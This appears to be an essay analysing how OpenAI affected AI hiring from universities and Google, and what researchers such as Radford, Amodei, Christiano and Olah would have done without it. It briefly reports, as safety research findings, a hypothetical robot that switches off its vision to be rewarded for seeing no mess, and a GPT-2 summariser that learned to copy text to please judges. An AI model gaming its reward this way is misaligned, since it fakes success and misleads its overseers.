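The study misses people who stopped publishing when they left. There may be many of them, because Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year. But Jurowetzki and colleagues found a smaller but far from negligible flow from companies back to universities, so the gross number of departures overstates the universities' loss.

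OpenAI was responsible for very little of this. Abbeel is the obvious example of a professor it hired in its first years. Even if it took five of Gofman and Jin's 211 professors, its share would be 2.4%, against 10.4% for Google and DeepMind. If all 52 people OpenAI employed in 2016 had been academics in the sample of Jurowetzki and colleagues, they would have been 1.1% of those who moved to companies. Akcigit and colleagues report that the rise in moves from universities to industry came mostly from young researchers joining companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history, and OpenAI was both smaller and newer than that.

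OpenAI mattered more to the universities than a headcount suggests, because it wanted some of the most gifted students in the field and its offers helped raise salaries for the rest. But Google, Facebook and Amazon would have kept hiring from the same departments without it. The universities would have lost almost as many people and had just as much trouble replacing them.

### OpenAI's hires from Google in the 2020s

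OpenAI later hired from Google on a much larger scale. *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, which reproduces parts of a Business Insider report, says that OpenAI grew from around 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 4,000. Roughly a quarter of the hires came from Google, the largest source, and nearly half of all hires in the last three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft. *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* attributes the figures to Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks people's employment. A quarter of 3,000 new employees is about 750, more than 13 times OpenAI's staff in July 2017.

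An earlier count is harder to interpret. Some time after the release of ChatGPT, Inshorts' *OpenAI hired over 90 former Google, Meta employees* reported that OpenAI had over 200 employees, including 59 who had worked at Google and 34 who had worked at Meta. The share from Google was almost 30% if OpenAI had close to 200 employees, but about 6% if it already had close to 1,000. The count also seems to include anyone who had ever worked at Google, even if they left years before joining OpenAI.

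The later figures don't apply to 2016. Only one of OpenAI's nine founding members left a job at Google, and only one of the 15 new staff in the January 2017 list had worked at a frontier lab. Ian Goodfellow, Dario Amodei and Rafał Józefowicz came from Google between the founding and that list, so the share from frontier labs in roughly the first year was higher than the two lists suggest. But early OpenAI relied more on students and self-taught engineers than it did in the 2020s.

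Most of the later hires were probably not researchers. By then OpenAI was selling products to a very large number of people, and it needed salespeople, lawyers and managers. The Business Insider extracts name the chief executives of Slack and Instacart among OpenAI's prominent recruits. A product manager who left Google for OpenAI in 2025 does not count as a relocated or added researcher, and Google could replace her much more easily than it could have replaced Sutskever.

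The researchers among them also had more choice than those of 2016, when OpenAI was almost the only younger lab they could join. Wayt reports in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* that xAI hired at least 40 former Google employees in a little over two years after Musk founded it in 2023. Pasricha, in *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, found former members of Google Brain and DeepMind throughout the leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Even without OpenAI, someone who wanted to leave Google for a younger lab in 2024 could have done so, provided that the other labs still existed.

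But OpenAI's earlier success had influenced those choices and had also changed Google. Suppose Google created a research post in 2023 to catch up with ChatGPT, hired a new graduate for it, and lost her to OpenAI in 2025. A staff directory would show OpenAI taking a researcher from Google, but Google might never have hired her if OpenAI hadn't existed.

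## What the same researchers would have worked on elsewhere

Some of OpenAI's early recruits probably worked on the same problems there as they would have at Google. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI before he went to Google. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he recalls that one of his jobs was to explain how OpenAI was more than a smaller Google Brain for people who lived in San Francisco and disliked the commute.

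John Schulman's work might have been much the same elsewhere. As a student at Berkeley he developed trust region policy optimisation, which makes trial-and-error learning more stable by limiting how much the system can change at each step. At OpenAI he developed a simpler successor. In a July 2017 email in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used an older version of OpenAI's algorithm for its simulated parkour results. DeepMind had tried to hire Schulman, so without OpenAI he might have developed the algorithm there. DeepMind could use it anyway because OpenAI published it.

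Researchers are less likely to have done the same work elsewhere if it needed many machines or colleagues, because a lab would have had to choose it over other projects.

### Machines and colleagues for one project

In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks, and that FAIR had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, or about 11 for each of its 55 staff. Sutskever gave no total for DeepMind, but thought it allowed 50 to each researcher working on what he called "question asking" and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo.

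Sutskever had left Google 19 months earlier. He also had a reason to make the gap look large, because he was trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI needed 5,000 GPUs, which would cost up to $12 million to buy. But even if Google Brain had only a tenth of the GPUs he thought, it still had about 17 times as many as OpenAI.

A lab with far fewer machines can still give one project a larger share of them. Luan says researchers at Google Brain used credits to buy time on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs. He describes the usual team there as a researcher and a few friends writing a paper. At OpenAI, he saw his job as persuading people to work together on a few good ideas, moving resources to the ones that worked and closing down some of the others.

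Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people at Google Brain shared 100,000 GPUs equally, and that OpenAI had 600 in total. A team of four at Google would have 400, while an OpenAI project with half of the company's machines would have 300. But a Google researcher who needed 2,000 for one experiment would have to combine the shares of 20 people. OpenAI could not run that experiment with 600 GPUs, but if it bought 4,000, a couple of managers could assign half of them to one project. So the small lab has an advantage only in experiments too large for a team's ordinary share, and only once it can afford the machines. OpenAI could afford them later, after a demonstration of GPT-2, its second GPT language model, helped bring in Microsoft's first $1 billion.

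OpenAI could concentrate its people on one project sooner. Eleven researchers would have been a fifth of its staff in July 2017. It was already doing something like this with Dota 2, and every experiment on that project used more than 1,000 CPU cores.

Luan worked at Google shortly before he co-founded Adept, so his account of the credits may not apply to 2016 or 2017. He also helped run OpenAI in the way he recommends. But he had led research at both companies, and few other people could compare them from experience.

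### Radford's language models

Before Alec Radford joined OpenAI in 2016, his start-up, Indico, had built language models for customers such as insurance companies, Pressman reports. His route to the first GPT model began with a much smaller project, a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews containing about 8 billion words. The network, which he, Rafał Józefowicz and Sutskever described in April 2017, also learned to recognise whether a review was favourable. Pearce, in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, thinks of it as "GPT-0" and notes that it trained for a month on four GPUs.

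Four GPUs were less than 1% of OpenAI's supply and less than a tenth of what Sutskever thought DeepMind allowed one researcher for asking questions. A good university group could have obtained that many.

Google's researchers published the transformer two months later. Radford was still trying to build a language model, and Sutskever saw the transformer's value immediately, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter summarising Steven Levy's reporting for *Wired*. In 2018 Radford and his colleagues used it for GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. According to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), they trained the model on 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, and refined it on material that included questions and answers from Quora.

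There is no sign that Radford needed formal approval. Brockman said in 2023 that OpenAI liked Radford and was "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted". He said this after ChatGPT had made that policy look wise, but the emails from the time are consistent with it. Sutskever's report to Musk in June 2017 covers Dota, robotics and self-play, in which programs improve by competing with one another. It doesn't mention the review model, unless that was one of the "few more cool smaller projects" at the end. In January 2018 Brockman still told Musk that self-play was OpenAI's credible path on the software side. So at first Radford had Sutskever's interest and the freedom to work on a cheap, low-priority project, but not the concentrated support that Luan describes.

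Newcomers at Google had much the same freedom. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) quotes a member of the first class who enjoyed being free to choose her own research topics, including language. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) reports that residents found mentors to help them pursue their ideas. Google was advertising the residency in both articles, but Raffel's *My Year at Brain*, on a personal website, makes a similar point by comparing the residency to a year in a doctorate. Radford described his job at OpenAI in almost the same way.

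Google may also have given some residents a lot of computing power. Sutskever told Musk that Google had recently used about a hundred times the usual amount to optimise the design of a classifier. He may have been thinking of the work of Barret Zoph, a resident who worked with Quoc Le on using one neural network to design another. If so, Zoph had far more computing power than Radford needed for his first language model.

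Luke Metz, a similar researcher who was Radford's co-author at Indico, had this freedom as a Google resident. In his first months there, he worked on improving generative adversarial networks, as he and Radford had done together. Radford moved towards language instead. Perhaps OpenAI encouraged that change, but the two friends may simply have had different interests.

The residency lasted only a year, so Radford would have needed a permanent job at Google to get as far as GPT-1. Many of the first residents got one, but the one-year limit gave residents a reason to choose projects that would quickly produce papers, and the first class of 27 published more than 30. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI did not encourage people to write papers, which may have made it easier for Radford to stay with one idea.

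Radford would probably have found DeepMind less welcoming. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by one of its former researchers, argues that a lab whose staff valued papers in elite journals was unlikely to spend heavily on a project like GPT-3. Unlike with Go, where success meant winning, nobody could say in advance what would count as success, and the money might have produced nothing. Relatively few of the people who wrote the GPT-3 paper had a conventional academic record in machine learning. The argument about money hardly applies to a model that needs four GPUs, but a lab with those values might not have hired someone without a degree.

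### Language work at the other labs

Google and its rivals also supported language research. By January 2017 Noam Shazeer had submitted a paper on "outrageously large" neural networks, with Azalia Mirhoseini, a resident, as second author. Other residents had written about language modelling and conversation. FAIR was working on machine translation without matched pairs of sentences. Luan says that while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he woke up every day worried that Shazeer, who had spoken of wanting a model with a trillion parameters, would get there first.

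Radford might even have found the same collaborators at Google. Sutskever would probably have stayed there without OpenAI, and Józefowicz had worked on language models at Google Brain before he left. The inventors of the transformer were there too. Google seems a better environment for the early work than OpenAI, provided Radford had met the right people in a much larger organisation.

He would have found it harder to turn the early work into a large project. Luan says Shazeer wanted to build a very large model but could not get enough colleagues and chips for it. If a researcher with Shazeer's record couldn't, a newcomer probably couldn't have either. At OpenAI, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1. Pearce's *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* lists six authors for GPT-2, including Luan and Sutskever, so people who controlled OpenAI's resources were now working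 on the project themselves.

The earlier estimate gave Radford a 0.8 chance of being at another frontier lab by the end of 2018. Suppose that, if he was, he had a 0.65 chance of working on general language models and a 0.2 chance of leading an effort that was getting a large share of the lab's machines. His overall chances would then have been

0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

These are guesses about Radford's own opportunities. Shazeer or someone else could have led the larger project without him.

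### What safety researchers did before they moved

Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, had already started working on AI safety at Google Brain with Chris Olah, who later followed him to OpenAI. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five ways an AI system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as an example. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. If only a person can judge whether it has cleaned properly, asking after every action would take too much of that person's time, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks.

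Christiano and Amodei worked on that second problem the following year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A network learned from the answers to predict a reward for each moment, and a second network learned to act so as to earn as much predicted reward as possible. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is roughly

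*P* = e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If two clips have equal total rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The table shows the employers that the authors listed on the two papers.

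| | 2016 paper | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Amodei, Olah, Dan Mané | – |
| DeepMind | – | Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg |
| OpenAI | Schulman | Christiano, Amodei |
| Universities | Christiano (Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford) | – |
| None listed | – | Tom Brown |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors, three at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also had six, three at DeepMind and two at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on both papers. They wrote the first while at Google and Berkeley, before either joined OpenAI, and could have written the second with DeepMind's researchers without moving. The subject of their research therefore did not depend on OpenAI, although the time and money they had for it might have.

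### More safety jobs or stronger models

One view is that OpenAI gave safety researchers jobs they could hardly have found elsewhere. In a conversation Anthropic recorded among its founders, Amodei says he and Olah began the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while he was putting off another project at Google. One founder, apparently Olah, remembers talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to win support for publishing it. At OpenAI, Amodei started a safety team, so he no longer had to fit the subject around other work.

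Brown's recollection in the same conversation supports this view. When he asked how to help with AI safety, some people told him he needed to be extremely good at decision theory, the study of rational choice. OpenAI told him he could help as an engineer, and he does not think there had really been an opportunity for that before. But three DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper, so another lab also paid people to do safety research. OpenAI added jobs, particularly for engineers, to a small existing job market.

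The other view is that OpenAI turned safety researchers towards building stronger models. Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Anthropic's founders say that the safety team did the research on scaling, partly because forecasts of AI progress would make other people take safety seriously. One of them says "the whole reason" for enlarging the models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough to learn properly from human feedback. The founders now sell large models, so they have an interest in presenting scaling as part of safety research.

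OpenAI's experiments give some support to their explanation. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* describes applying the 2017 method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The researchers had asked only for accuracy, but the people judging the summaries preferred sentences copied straight from the original, so the model learned to copy. The researchers would have had trouble discovering this with a model too weak to write a readable summary.

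The same method later made chatbots much more useful. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, Gwern lists Christiano and Amodei among the people whose judgement let OpenAI compete with richer labs, and notes that safety research has often made AI more capable. An experiment can advance both safety and capability, so it is hard to infer the effects of research from the researcher's motives.

Of the three researchers, Amodei probably owed the most to OpenAI, which gave him a safety team and the means to build very large models. He already had experience training large networks from his research at the Chinese company Baidu, before he went to Google. But at Google he might have struggled to gather machines and colleagues, as Shazeer did. Christiano could have continued working on human feedback at Berkeley, perhaps with DeepMind's help, though he would have been less likely to have a model like GPT-2 to try it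 on.

Olah's work seems to have changed the least, because OpenAI was one of several places where he studied interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He had worked at Google Brain on DeepDream, which makes pictures from the patterns a network has learned to detect. In an essay on interpretability, Amodei calls Olah one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme of it, and says that his view of that history comes from what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

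### The people who founded Anthropic

Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2023). Several of them had met before they worked at OpenAI. Olah met Amodei and the physicist Jared Kaplan at 19, on a visit to the Bay Area, and later sat next to Amodei at Google Brain. Jack Clark, then a journalist, met Amodei at a conference in 2015. Daniela Amodei worked for Brockman at Stripe and introduced him to her brother when Brockman was starting OpenAI.

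OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders several years of work on the same projects. They remember coming together around GPT-2, then the scaling laws and GPT-3. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the Amodeis say most of Anthropic's early employees had worked together before, at OpenAI, Google Brain, universities or start-ups, and wanted to get that group together for one focused piece of research.

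Without OpenAI, the same group would probably not have formed. The earlier estimates gave Brown a 0.45 chance of being at another frontier lab two years after his start at OpenAI, McCandlish 0.4 and Kaplan 0.1. If their choices were independent, the chance that all three would have reached such labs is

0.45 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.018,

or about 2%, and they might have gone to different ones. Their choices were not really independent, since Amodei had shown Kaplan results from AI models until Kaplan was convinced, and Kaplan remembers helping to recruit McCandlish. Amodei could have done the same from Google. But the chance for all three cannot be higher than Kaplan's own 10%.

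Amodei and Olah might still have left Google to start a company with other people. Amodei said he left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model. That reason would not have applied in the same form, but other researchers found enough reasons to leave Google in 2021. He would have had more difficulty raising money without credit for GPT-3. By September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from investors that included Google, which was therefore helping to fund the work of its former employees Amodei, Olah and Brown.
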